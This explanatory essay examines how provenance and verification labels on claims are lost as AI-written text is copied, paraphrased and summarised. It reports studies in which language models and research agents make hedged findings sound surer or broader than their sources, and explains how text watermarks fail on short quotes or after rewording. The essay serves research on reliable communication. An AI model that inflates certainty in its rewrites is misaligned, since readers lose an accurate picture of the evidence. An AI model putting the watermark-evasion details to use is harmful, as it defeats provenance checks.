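# Whether epistemic status labels survive as AI outputs flow downstream

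## What a status label is and how it can be lost

An epistemic status label is a note attached to a claim that shows where the claim came from or whether anyone has checked it. These labels matter more now that language models write much of what people read, because a model's sentence looks the same whether or not anyone has checked it.

Suppose an analyst saves a chatbot's answer as "drug A may reduce B (written by a model, not checked)". A colleague copies the line into a briefing and removes the mention of the model to fit house style, leaving "drug A may reduce B (not checked)". Someone else runs the briefing through a summariser, which keeps the sentence but cuts the bracket. Then a consultant who needs a short bullet for a slide writes "drug A reduces B". Nobody lied, and each edit had an ordinary reason, but the slide presents as a finding a claim that nobody checked.

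Each of those three steps is a handoff, where a claim passes from one document, model or person to the next. Status loss happens when a claim passes through a handoff without its label. The change from "may reduce" to "reduces" is a certainty distortion, because a rewrite that should have preserved the meaning made the text sound more certain. If a reader trusts the slide because a consultancy produced it, the claim has gained more standing than its evidence supports. This is commonly called laundering or, more neutrally, status upgrade.

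### Provenance and validation

A provenance label, such as "written by a model", records who or what produced a claim and from which sources. A validation label, such as "not checked", records whether anyone has checked the claim and, if so, who, how, and with what result. People often confuse the two, usually by reading "AI-generated" as "unreliable" and a human byline as some guarantee of reliability.

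Whether a person or a machine produced a claim doesn't determine whether it has been validated, or vice versa. A newspaper columnist's hunch about drug A has a human author and no validation. A mathematical proof that a language model writes in Lean, a formal language in which a small program checks every step, is machine-made and about as well checked as anything can be. The Lean proof also has a re-checkable label, because anyone can run the checker again and recover the verdict from the proof itself. Losing the "checked" note therefore hardly matters.

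A chain can therefore drop one label and keep the other, as the briefing did. With a rule that preserved only machine origin, the slide's reader would have known that a model wrote the claim but not whether a pharmacologist had since confirmed it. Knowing the origin may not make readers more careful either. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* found that an AI label changed who people thought had written a policy message but did not significantly change how much the message persuaded them.

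### Four carriers

A label's carrier is whatever holds it. The carrier can be the wording of the text, a record attached to the text, a signal embedded in it, or an external register.

Wording means the "may" in "may reduce", or a phrase like "a model suggests". It survives anything that copies the words exactly, including retyping and a photo of a screen. Paraphrasing and shortening can remove it, and researchers have measured how often this happens when language models do the rewriting. While the wording lasts, it affects models that read it. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models a premise and a hypothesis about an everyday scene, then a new sentence bearing on the hypothesis, introduced by either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 model set-ups, the hearsay version moved the model's probability 2.0 to 8.9 points less, where the main effect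 of the new sentence was 16 to 29 points. An edit that cuts the attribution therefore also removes this modest reduction. In several set-ups, the hearsay wording also made the model's probability move in the wrong direction more often.

An attached record is stored alongside the text, such as in a file's metadata or a spreadsheet column headed "verified by". Examples include data cards, which describe a dataset's origin, contents, processing and limits, and Content Credentials, which are signed metadata that record a file's creation and edits. A record can hold names, dates and methods that wouldn't fit in a hedge. But when someone copies a sentence and pastes it elsewhere, the record doesn't go with it. Converting the file to another format often removes the record too, as does any software that discards fields it doesn't recognise.

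The usual signal in the text is a watermark, a statistical pattern in the generator's word choices that a detector with the key can recognise. It is copied along with the text, so nobody has to remember to include it. Thorough rewriting or translation removes it, and a short quotation such as "drug A may reduce B", which has five words, is far too short to show the pattern. A watermark also cannot record the result of later checking, because the model adds it while generating the text.

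An outside register, such as a publisher's list of retracted papers or a model provider's log of its own outputs, stores the label separately from the text. Editing the text can't damage the entry, but it can remove the identifier that links to it or change the wording until a search no longer finds a match. The register can also shut down, or, probably most often, the reader never looks. An advantage of a register is that it can be updated after copies of the text have spread. If a trial refutes the claim about drug A next year, the slide will stay as it is, but someone can still correct the entry.

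### Where "epistemic status" notes come from

Bloggers were labeling their own writing well before chatbots. The pseudonymous blogger muflax (2011) gives an early explanation in *Epistemic State*. Muflax had changed position on some old texts and did not want to delete them, but worried that readers would take them as still endorsed. Muflax therefore put a marker on every page, including the page that explains the markers, which is marked "believed".

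Gwern took the idea from muflax and says so in *About This Website*. Gwern kept tags such as "log" and "fiction" for pages that make no real claims, but replaced the belief tags with an eight-step scale from "certain" to "impossible". A separate tag records how finished a page is, which is sensible because a page's polish doesn't determine whether it is right. Scott Alexander then brought the habit to a much larger audience on his blog Slate Star Codex. In *Epistemic Disclosure*, Appleton counts Alexander among the earliest well-known bloggers to label posts this way and gives "total conjecture" as a sample status.

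By 2018 epistemic status notes had become common enough on the forum LessWrong that Raemon (2018), in *[Feature Idea] Epistemic Status*, proposed a built-in field for them, with options such as "exploratory", "my best guess" and "authoritative". A commenter called quanticle traced the practice from muflax through Gwern to Alexander and criticised how it had changed. On this account, the labels lost precision as the practice passed from one writer to the next, because Alexander replaced Gwern's fixed scale with free text and other writers then used the free text for jokes. By then, quanticle ignored most of the notes.

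Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, objected that a fixed list loses nuance. Quanticle replied that this constrains the writer but helps the reader, who can compare articles or have software filter them. Quanticle's argument is stronger for labels that must survive handoffs, because a program can copy a field with four possible values but can't interpret a witticism. Raemon also pointed out that authors who wrote on their own blogs and cross-posted to LessWrong would have no status field in the original and would have to add one by hand.

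Most of these notes report the author's confidence, which is neither provenance nor validation. *Epistemic status an explainer and some thoughts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the note covers how confident the author is, how much reputation they will stake, and what tests the thesis has passed. Only the tests are a validation label. Raemon's *Epistemic Effort* (2016) came closer to one by asking writers to state the work they had done. It told writers to put "thought about it musingly" if they hadn't spent at least five timed minutes trying to refute the idea.

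### The arithmetic of loss

Let *r* be the probability that a handoff keeps the label, given that the claim itself gets through. If *r* is the same at every handoff and the handoffs are independent, the label survives *n* handoffs with probability *r*ⁿ. At *r* = 0.9, the label has about a 59% chance of surviving five handoffs (0.9⁵). Raising that chance to 90% would require an *r* of about 0.98.

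When handoffs differ in how likely they are to keep the label, their probabilities multiply, and the lowest one largely determines the result. Four handoffs at 0.99 and one at 0.2 give about 0.19.

Handoffs in real chains may not be independent, which can make a label more or less likely to survive than the formula predicts. If the same software performs all five handoffs, it may either strip the label at the first one or never strip it. With a 0.9 chance that it never does, the label survives with probability 0.9 instead of 0.59. The effect is smaller when some people are more careful than others. If half of all chains run through people who keep every label and half through people who keep 80%, the average is still 0.9 per handoff, but survival after five is 0.66. Labels can also weaken before they vanish, which lowers survival. "Not checked" becomes "preliminary", which the next editor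 cuts more readily than "not checked". The formula also leaves out anyone who goes back to the source and restores the label. It roughly shows how small losses add up, but it is a poor forecast for any particular document.

Losing labels also changes what a reader can infer from an unlabeled claim. Suppose 60 of 100 claims start out labeled "unverified" and the other 40 are verified and unlabeled. If 40% of the labels are lost, which is roughly the loss from five handoffs that each preserve 90% of them, 24 unverified claims will look the same as the 40 verified ones. The share of unlabeled claims that are unverified rises from zero to 24/64, or 37.5%.

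In general, if a share *p* of claims is marked at first and a fraction *m* of the marks is lost, the unverified share among unmarked claims is *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*). If 20% of claims are marked at first instead of 60%, losing the same 40% of marks makes this share 0.08/0.88, or 9%. The table combines this formula with the survival formula, at *r* = 0.9.

| Handoffs | Labels surviving | Unverified among unmarked, if 60% start marked | Unverified among unmarked, if 20% start marked |
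|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 13% | 2% |
| 3 | 73% | 29% | 6% |
| 5 | 59% | 38% | 9% |
| 10 | 35% | 49% | 14% |

The gap between the last two columns comes entirely from the share of unverified material entering the chain. If easily produced machine text raises that share, an unmarked claim becomes less reliable even if editors and programs preserve labels as well as before. Readers who formed their habits when unverified claims were rare or usually marked will trust unmarked claims too much.

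Readers can still learn something from a missing mark, as long as some marks survive. In the first example, 37.5% of unmarked claims are unverified, compared with 60% of all claims. Once every mark is gone, the two figures are the same and a missing mark carries no information. This also makes the optimistic assumption that writers mark every unverified claim to begin with.

### When people forget the source

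Labels can also become separated from claims in a reader's memory. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, had Yale students read short articles on four disputed topics, including whether anyone could yet build a workable atomic submarine. Only the source named at the end of an article varied, so some students saw the submarine article credited to Robert Oppenheimer and others saw the same text credited to *Pravda*.

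Immediately after reading, the net share of cases in which opinion had moved towards the article was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for untrusted ones. Four weeks later, the share had fallen by 10.7 points for trusted sources and risen by 7.4 points for untrusted ones, to about 12% and 14%. The main analysis includes only the 61 students who attended all three sessions.

The recall data only partly fit the explanation that the students forgot who had written what. Among students who had not already shared an untrusted source's view, 93% could name the source immediately and 55% could still name it when asked four weeks later, so more than half had kept the label. Hovland and Weiss concluded that opinions can shift even when people remember the source, if the content no longer brings it to mind. They had too few students to check whether those who forgot the source were the ones whose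 opinions had shifted.

The headnote above the article also contains a small status upgrade, the claim that lies "seemed to be remembered better than truths". The students had read identical texts, and their scores on factual questions after four weeks did not differ significantly, at 64.5% correct for trusted sources and 66.7% for untrusted ones.

Psychologists call the delayed gain for a distrusted message the sleeper effect, and it is weaker than the 1951 figures suggest. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) pooled 72 data sets. Persuasion by trusted sources faded by 0.21 standard deviations over time. People given a reason to distrust a message moved toward its position by 0.08, but so did people who had read no message. On average, distrusted messages don't become more convincing than ordinary drift would explain. There is solid evidence, however, that a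 trusted source's advantage over a distrusted one shrinks.

Kumkale and Albarracín found a real increase in persuasion only when the warning came after the message, and when readers saw the message repeatedly, cared about the issue or already knew something about it. Hovland and Weiss printed their sources at the end of each article, and the analyst's bracketed note about drug A, "written by a model, not checked", also comes after the claim.

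## How rewriting and summarising change the certainty of a claim

Readers who forget an epistemic status label can look it up again, unless they have only a rewritten version that dropped it. Language models now do much of this rewriting, and researchers have begun to count how often it makes a claim sound more certain.

### How wording carries status

A writer can hedge the claim that drug A reduces B with "may", with a verb that leaves the truth open ("the trial suggests"), with an attribution ("according to the manufacturer") or with a note ("unverified"). Removing any of these leaves a grammatical sentence about A and B, so the loss is easy to miss. A summariser with a word limit has good reason to cut them first. A paraphraser has to find another word for "may", and the obvious candidates ("can", "could", "is likely to") differ in strength.

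Conventions for hedging also differ between communities. Shao and Sourati (2025), in *Measuring and Analyzing Subjective Uncertainty in Scientific Communications*, scored the wording of conclusions in abstracts from ten fields and found that expressed certainty varied significantly by field, year and country. They also labelled 949 sentences from life-science papers by hand, 237 as uncertain, 50 as certain and 662 as neutral, which suggests that most scientific sentences have no conspicuous marker of certainty or uncertainty. Where there is a hedge, its weight depends partly on how common such hedging is in the writer's community.

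People dropped hedges from claims long before language models did. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, put the share of human-written scientific findings that become inflated as they pass between media outlets at around 30%. They base this on three earlier studies: Brechman and colleagues (2009) on cancer-genetics press releases and the resulting press coverage, Sumner and colleagues (2016) on press releases and health news, and Wuehrl and colleagues (2024) on reports of scientific findings. The three studies cover different material, so 30% is a rough estimate of how often findings were inflated when people did all the rewriting.

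Explicit uncertainty labels can be lost too. Hu (2026) found in *Silence Is Endorsement* that ordinary summaries sometimes drop an "unverified" mark, that compressed memory notes often do, and that models reading the text without the mark then make different decisions.

### Measuring certainty distortion

Belem and colleagues asked language models for rewrites that should preserve meaning, then measured whether the expressed certainty had moved. Let c(x) be the certainty that a text x expresses, from 0 to 1. For an original x₀ and a model's version x_M, the change is

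δ(x₀, x_M) = c(x_M) − c(x₀)

A positive δ means that the rewrite sounds surer than the original. Certainty distortion, or CD, is the share of pairs in a dataset D with any change at all:

CD(D) = E[ 1(δ ≠ 0) ]

Here 1(δ ≠ 0) equals 1 when the certainty changed and 0 when it did not, and E is the average over the dataset. CD splits into an upward part (δ > 0) and a downward part (δ < 0). It does not depend on whether the claim is true. Repeating a false claim with the same confidence as the source therefore doesn't count as distortion, but changing "may" to "is" does, even if the claim later proves correct.

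The team tested the models on 397 single-sentence findings from SPICED, a dataset that pairs scientific findings with news and social media versions of them. They also used 800 sentences from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-ray reports from a Boston hospital, and chose half of these because they expressed uncertainty. Each model paraphrased all the sentences. It also rewrote the scientific findings as a *New York Times* journalist would and simplified the radiology sentences for a patient.

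The team couldn't measure c(x) directly, so it estimated δ by having another language model, gpt-5.4-mini, compare the original with the rewrite. The model saw them as "Text A" and "Text B", without being told which was which, reasoned about the wording, and chose one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed. If the two answers agreed in direction but differed in strength, the team kept the weaker one. If they conflicted, it counted the pair as a tie.

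To check the judge, the team had 129 people each rate 20 pairs from a set of 240. The raters agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's α of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The judge's answers still tracked the average human rating better than a typical individual's did, with a rank correlation of 0.47 against 0.34, so the judge is a reasonable stand-in for a crowd. But it can't remove the ambiguity in the question itself, since people evidently disagree about whether a text has become more certain when the change is subtle.

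The judge also produces false positives. An early version reported a shift in 13 of 100 pairs that the team had built to be equally certain, nine of them upward. Some of those shifts may be real, since the three authors who checked a sample of the material agreed poorly on which pairs were equal. The same version caught 99 of 100 deliberate decreases and 91 of 100 deliberate increases.

### What one rewrite does

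The table gives the percentage of outputs in which the judge saw any change of certainty, for the five models in the main experiment.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 37.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 43.0 |
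| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 49.4 |

Rewriting claims as news distorted their certainty the most. One original claim was that certain studies "provide evidence" that growth factors can be used to engineer regrowth in an amputation wound. Claude Haiku 4.5 opened its version with "Scientists have discovered", and Gemini's began almost the same way. gpt-5.4-nano kept "provide evidence", which fits its lower score.

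Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, usually 1.5 to 2 times as often. On the science tasks, however, gpt-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 raised and lowered it about equally often, and on radiology Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it.

These averages include both hedged and unhedged sentences, but the hedged ones matter more for status labels. Among the least certain quarter of scientific findings, every model except gpt-5.4-nano raised the certainty of 50 to 75%. Among the most certain quarter, the models lowered the certainty of 20 to 50%. Some movement towards the middle is inevitable, because a text at the bottom of the scale can only go up, but the two groups were the same size and the upward movement was larger. Claude Haiku and Gemini also strengthened about 20% of the findings in the most certain group, in one case changing "We show" to "Our analysis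 proves".

The 75% figure includes even the shifts that the judge called slight. If only the "clearly" answers count, news rewriting distorts between 4.3% and 15.6% of findings, depending on the model. Four of the five models still raise certainty more often than they lower it on this stricter count, by ratios of 1.4 to 1.8.

The measured rates also depend on the judge. Belem and colleagues repeated the measurement with an older classifier, trained on human certainty ratings, that scores each text separately. It found changes in certainty in 29 to 42% of news rewrites and 6 to 13% of radiology paraphrases. These figures are probably too low, because the classifier often missed increases in the controlled tests. With both methods, changes are more common in news rewrites than in paraphrases and in science than in radiology, and most models tend to increase certainty. The low radiology rates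 are the least reliable, since gpt-5.4-nano's 12.5% on simplified reports is no higher than the early judge's false-alarm rate.

Belem and colleagues suggest that the gap between science and radiology may arise because scientific findings resemble sentences in the models' training data, which could pull a paraphrase towards familiar, firmer phrasing. A radiology sentence describes one patient about whom the model has no prior information. Part of the gap could also come from the prompts. The prompt for paraphrasing science included an instruction to avoid copying phrases from the source, and the radiology prompt did not. The prompt for simplifying radiology, which produced the lowest rates for most of the models, required them to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretation.

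The results for whole documents are less settled. The team had models paraphrase and summarise 500 abstracts from 2020, a year chosen to ensure that people had written them all. Of the claims that could be matched, 15 to 25% changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. In full radiology findings, only 2 to 5% of sentences changed in certainty. Matching claims between two long texts introduces errors, and the team has not validated this step against human ratings.

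### Are people any better?

SPICED also includes news sentences that people wrote about the same findings. Belem and colleagues ran their judge on these and found a change of certainty in 23.9% of them, compared with 44.3 to 75.3% of the models' news versions.

This comparison has no controls. The journalists had more context than a single sentence, nobody had asked them to preserve its meaning, and they may have had editorial reasons for their wording. The selection of pairs probably also makes them look more accurate than they were. The team kept only findings whose news version human raters had scored as a close match (at least 4 out of 5), so the sample may exclude the worst human distortions. The figure does make it hard to argue that models merely reproduce the average habits of science journalists, but it can't establish that a journalist given the same sentence and instruction would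 do better.

### Five rewrites in a row

Belem and colleagues also ran chains in which each model paraphrased its own output up to five times, and compared every version with the original. In the scientific chains, nearly all the change in certainty came with the first paraphrase. In the radiology chains, certainty kept rising. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Across models, the share of sentences that had become more certain grew by 13 to 20 percentage points between the first paraphrase and the fifth, while the share that had become less certain barely changed.

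One sentence began as "There could be tiny pleural effusions", meaning small amounts of fluid around the lungs. Two edits, each of which looks small, changed this to effusions that "may be present" and then to effusions that "are present".

The *r*ⁿ formula predicts a much faster loss than was measured. If the first paraphrase raises the certainty of 20% of sentences, *r* is 0.8, and five independent handoffs would leave 0.8⁵, or 33%, without an increase. For Claude Haiku the actual figure was 60%, which a constant *r* of about 0.90 would give. The mismatch is larger for scientific findings. One paraphrase raised certainty in 26.7% of them on average, so five independent handoffs would leave only 21% without an increase, but the share hardly changed after the first paraphrase.

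The handoffs here are not independent, because the same model does them all and is unlikely to change a sentence again once it has put it into its preferred phrasing. Radiology may differ because its sources have more hedges to lose, with 4.84 hedging expressions per 100 words compared with 1.54 in the scientific sources. Belem and colleagues suggest this as a possible contributor but have not tested it. In the radiology chains they plotted sentence by sentence, a sentence that had become more certain than its source rarely reverted.

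The flat scientific curve is reassuring only for chains like those in the experiment. In an office, one model may summarise a paper, another may turn the summary into a briefing, and a person may cut the briefing down to a slide. Each has its own preferred phrasing, so each could cause another first-rewrite jump. The study did not mix models or tasks within a chain. Chains that pass a structured record alongside the text are also a different case.

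### Larger models and better instructions

Most of the five models in the main experiment are small and cheap, so Belem and colleagues also tested larger versions from three companies on news rewriting. Among Anthropic's Claude models, distortion fell from 74.8% for Haiku 4.5 to 66.8% for Sonnet 4.6 and 55.7% for Opus 4.7. For Google's Gemini, it fell only from 75.3% to 69.5%. For OpenAI's full-size GPT-5.4, it was 46.1%, slightly higher than for the nano version.

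The direction of the errors also varied between models. GPT-5.4 raised certainty in 15.1% of news rewrites and lowered it in 31.0%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash raised it in 49.9% and lowered it in 19.6%. The claim that language models inflate certainty is therefore too broad a summary of this study, at least for news. In radiology paraphrases, the larger models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, except for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which raised it in 11.4% of sentences and lowered it in 15.6%. Larger models did not consistently do better on these paraphrases.

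The team added three instructions to the prompt, one after another: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate, and preserve the degree of certainty in the original. With all three in place, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for scientific paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The first two instructions reduced both increases and decreases in certainty, but increases still outweighed decreases. The two became roughly balanced only when the team added the instruction about certainty.

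Balancing increases and decreases in certainty helps someone studying thousands of rewrites, because the errors cancel out on average. It does little for a doctor reading one sentence, since about 40% of sentences still came out either more certain or less certain than their source. Belem and colleagues suggest that software could compare each rewrite with its original and reject any that change the level of certainty, but they did not build such a system.

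### Why it happens

Random variation in the models' word choices did not cause the distortion. In experiments where the models always picked the most probable next word, distortion rose by 9 to 20%, and most of the additional changes made claims more certain.

Shortening explains part of the increase in certainty. Shorter outputs were more likely to sound surer, as one would expect if hedges are among the words cut. But several models also raised certainty in roughly 45 to 55% of news rewrites that were within one word of the original's length. A model can do this by replacing a word, such as "suggests" with "proves".

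Belem and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between how far a model supported a scientific claim and whether it strengthened or weakened that claim (a rank correlation of about −0.1). They measured support by asking the models how far they supported or opposed each claim.

One possible explanation is that models learn the conventions of a genre during training and apply them whatever the source says, so a request for news produces the confident tone of news. This would fit the high news rates, though it explains less about plain paraphrasing. Another is that the change may come from the later stage of training, in which developers tune a model towards answers that people rate highly. Belem and colleagues point to earlier work on question answering, where human raters penalised expressions of uncertainty and models trained on their preferences favoured emphatic wording. Nobody has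 yet shown that the same process affects rewriting. A direct test would compare the same model before and after that stage on the same sentences.

### Summaries that widen the claim

A summary can keep every "may" and still overstate a study by applying its result to more people or situations than the study examined. One trial found that the drug dulaglutide, at two specified doses, was "superior to placebo" in improving blood-sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for youths with the condition. It omitted the doses, the period and the placebo comparison, which are part of the claim's validation label because they record what the trial checked.

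In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested 4,900 summaries from ten models for generalised conclusions. The sources were 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals. Two coders checked the conclusions of each text for three features: a generic, which is an unquantified statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective"; a shift from past to present tense, which stretches a result beyond the sample; and a recommendation where the original only described a finding. A text with any of the three counted as generalised. A third coder, who did not know where the texts came from, checked 100 of them, and agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

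Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. When models summarised the same abstracts from a simple prompt, the number of summaries with one was 89 for Llama 3.3 70B, 65 for ChatGPT-4o, 46 for DeepSeek, 41 for ChatGPT-4.5, 40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 19 for Claude 2. Across all the abstracts, neither Claude 2 nor its two successors differed significantly from the source texts.

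Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models with expert writers. *NEJM Journal Watch* publishes short summaries of medical research for doctors, and its summaries of the 100 articles were not significantly more generalised than the articles themselves. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. The paper calls this "nearly five times more likely", which overstates it a little, because odds grow faster than proportions. The paper also gives a figure of 39 times for Llama 3.3, although 89 summaries had generalised conclusions compared with 20 abstracts, which is about four and a half times as many. The experts were writing for other experts, and a university press office, with more reason to hype a result, might have done worse.

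Surprisingly, the odds of a generalised conclusion nearly doubled when Peters and Chin-Yee told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, but the instructions Belem and colleagues added reduced distortion. The two teams measured different things, but the wording may also matter, because "preserve the degree of certainty" specifies which error to avoid and "be accurate" does not. The studies also differed on temperature, the setting that controls randomness. Setting it to zero cut the odds of overgeneralising by 76% in the 2025 study but increased certainty distortion in the 2026 study, so neither zero nor a higher temperature is a safe general recommendation.

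Some of the changes the coders counted as broader claims are mild, such as "was associated with" becoming "is associated with", which many readers would not object to. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared each summary with the original text and did not assess whether the evidence justified the broader claim. The original is the right standard for someone who asked only for a summary.

A preprint of *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models may overuse generics when summarising because they overrate them. The paper found that laypeople judged scientific generics to be more credible and more widely applicable than most scientists did, and that ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them higher still. This gives the explanation some support, but it remains a hypothesis because a model's rating of a sentence and its habits when writing one could have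 separate causes.

### Newer models

Peters and Chin-Yee collected their last summaries in March 2025, so the individual rates are a poor guide to current models. There seems to be no direct replication on newer ones. The closest recent evidence concerns a harder task, in which a model searches for many documents and writes a report with citations. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, 2026) extracted the main conclusions from such reports by seven systems and gathered passages for and against each conclusion from the documents the report cited. A model judge then scored how far the conclusion went beyond this evidence, from 1 (not at all) to 5, with 3 or more counting as a material overstatement.

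Every system produced such overstatements on all four sets of questions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 25 to 27% of its conclusions, Claude Opus 5.5 in 45 to 54%, and Gemini Deep Research in 85 to 93%. Peters and Chin-Yee had recommended Claude for summarising science based on its 2025 results. These figures, together with Claude Haiku's news rewrites, suggest that such advice doesn't carry over well to other tasks or later versions. The absolute rates are probably somewhat too high, because when two people scored 73 of the conclusions, one confirmed only 62% of those that the judge had marked 3 or higher.

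Sometimes the system left out a qualification that it had never seen. Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2% of the pages it cited. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% and worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore gave both models the full text of the cited documents, instructions to match each claim to its evidence, or both. For Sonnet 5, the share of materially overstated conclusions fell from 61% to 51% with the documents alone, to 44% with the instructions alone, and to 25% with both. For Luna, both together cut the share from 29% to 12%, and the reports grew longer rather than losing content.

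## Watermarks and signed metadata as marks of machine origin

Anyone who edits a sentence can easily cut its hedge. AI companies have developed two marks of machine origin that don't depend on editors to preserve them. A watermark is a pattern in a model's word choices, and Content Credentials are a signed record stored inside a file. In August 2026 the European Union began to require machine-readable marks on AI output, and several large developers now watermark their text.

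### Green lists

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described the method that much later work starts from. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. The watermark comes in just before the draw:

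1. Software feeds the previous token and a key into a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
3. The software adds a bonus, δ, to the score of every green token.
4. The model draws its token as usual, and the next step starts with a new split.

Suppose a model has written "The trial results were" and finds "promising" and "encouraging" equally likely. If only "promising" is green and the bonus is 2, "promising" becomes about 7.4 times as likely as "encouraging" (e²). After a different word, "encouraging" may be green instead, so readers don't see one word cropping up everywhere. After "Barack", the model will almost certainly write "Obama" even if it isn't green, because a bonus of 2 is too small to make another word more likely. This protects the quality of the text, but predictable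 text therefore carries very little of the mark.

Detection requires the key and the text but not the model. The detector recomputes each split and counts the green tokens. Someone who writes without knowing the lists will land on green about a share γ of the time. If a text has *T* tokens and *G* of them are green, the score is

z = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green tokens exceeds what chance would give. With a threshold of 4, about three unmarked texts in 100,000 would be flagged. This rate holds only if tokens are independent, which they aren't in repetitive text, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once.

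In their test, a small open model wrote 200-token passages in the style of news articles, with half the vocabulary green. The detector caught 98.4% of them at the threshold of 4. Most of the misses were predictable passages, often ones where the model repeated human text it had memorised.

### How much text the mark needs

If the green list contains a quarter of the vocabulary (γ = 0.25), a text of 200 tokens, about 150 words, would have 50 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of 6.1. A marked text of that length with 100 green tokens has a z-score of 8.2 and is easily detected. If someone rewords the text and 75 green tokens remain, z falls to 4.1, which is barely enough for detection.

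A single 25-token sentence quoted from the original, with half of its tokens green as in the full text, has a z of 2.9. That is below the threshold, although nobody has changed a word. A quotation with this share of green tokens needs about 48 tokens to reach the threshold of 4. A quotation from the reworded text would need about 192, because its surplus of green tokens is half as large, and halving the surplus quadruples the length required.

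The claim from the analyst's notes, "drug A may reduce B", has five words. If each is one token, z would be only 3.9, below the threshold, even if all five were green. Lowering the threshold would allow shorter quotations to be detected but would also cause more false alarms.

A stronger watermark makes short passages easier to detect. In one example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 28 of 36 tokens were green where chance would give 9, and z was 7.4. A 25-token sentence with the same share of green tokens would also be detected easily. But that example came from a small model with many options for what to write next, and a factual claim allows fewer. A drug name, a dose or a percentage leaves almost no choice of words. So a single quoted claim usually can't carry the watermark, especially if it is highly factual.

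Surrounding text dilutes the signal too. If someone pastes the 200-token passage unchanged into a report with 800 human-written tokens, the report has about 300 green tokens, where chance would give 250. Its z is 3.7, so a detector that scores the whole report misses a passage that would have scored 8.2 alone. Detectors can scan the report stretch by stretch instead, but each additional stretch is another chance of a false alarm, so the threshold has to rise.

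### SynthID-Text and its rivals

The green-list bonus slightly changes how a model writes. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in *Nature* in 2024, can avoid this on average by changing only how the model makes its random draw. It draws several candidates from the model's own probabilities, so a likely token can appear more than once, and then runs a tournament among them. In each round, a function of the key and the preceding tokens gives every candidate a 0 or a 1. The candidates are paired, a 1 beats a 0, and a coin flip settles ties. The winner of the final round becomes the next token.

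Suppose a model is equally likely to choose "promising" or "encouraging", and a one-round tournament draws two candidates and keeps the one with the higher score. If "promising" scores 1 and "encouraging" scores 0, "encouraging" wins only when both draws produce it, which happens a quarter of the time, so "promising" appears in 75% of cases instead of 50%. With another key or context, the reverse scores are equally likely, so over many contexts each word still appears half the time. A detector with the key measures how often the chosen tokens score 1. The share is 50% in unmarked text and 62.5% in watermarked text made up entirely of even choices like this one, and more rounds add more evidence. However, if the model is 98% sure of a word, the tournament can raise the alternative's probability only from 2% to about 4%.

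If the same run of preceding tokens comes up again, the software draws the next token without the watermark. Otherwise the watermark would bias the model toward the same next tokens every time it repeated a phrase.

Google uses SynthID-Text in Gemini and released the code through Hugging Face in 2024. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says that Claude uses a version of the same method. It also cites Google's test on live Gemini traffic, in which watermarked and unwatermarked answers got statistically indistinguishable shares of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

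Coverage varies by company, model and region. Anthropic began with models launched after 2 August 2026 and has since added older ones. Its support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists models as old as Claude Opus 3, but warns that six of the older ones may not carry the mark reliably if a developer changes the settings that control randomness. Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the mark to one region. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a watermark called textGrain on 5 October. TextGrain is on by default only for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, so whether text is marked can depend on where the user is. Businesses using OpenAI's API can turn it on anywhere, but it is off by default.

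### What remains after editing

Current watermarking schemes work well on unedited text. At a 1% false positive rate, OpenAI's detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones, according to Rijo. It did substantially worse on mathematics. The French company Mistral announced its own scheme on 2 December, and its *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports detection of 91 to 95% on 256-token outputs at a 0.1% false positive rate. Mistral found that its scheme beat both SynthID-Text and textGrain, while OpenAI had found that textGrain matched or beat the others it tested, including SynthID-Text. Developers tend to win their own comparisons, so these rankings are less informative than the overall detection rates.

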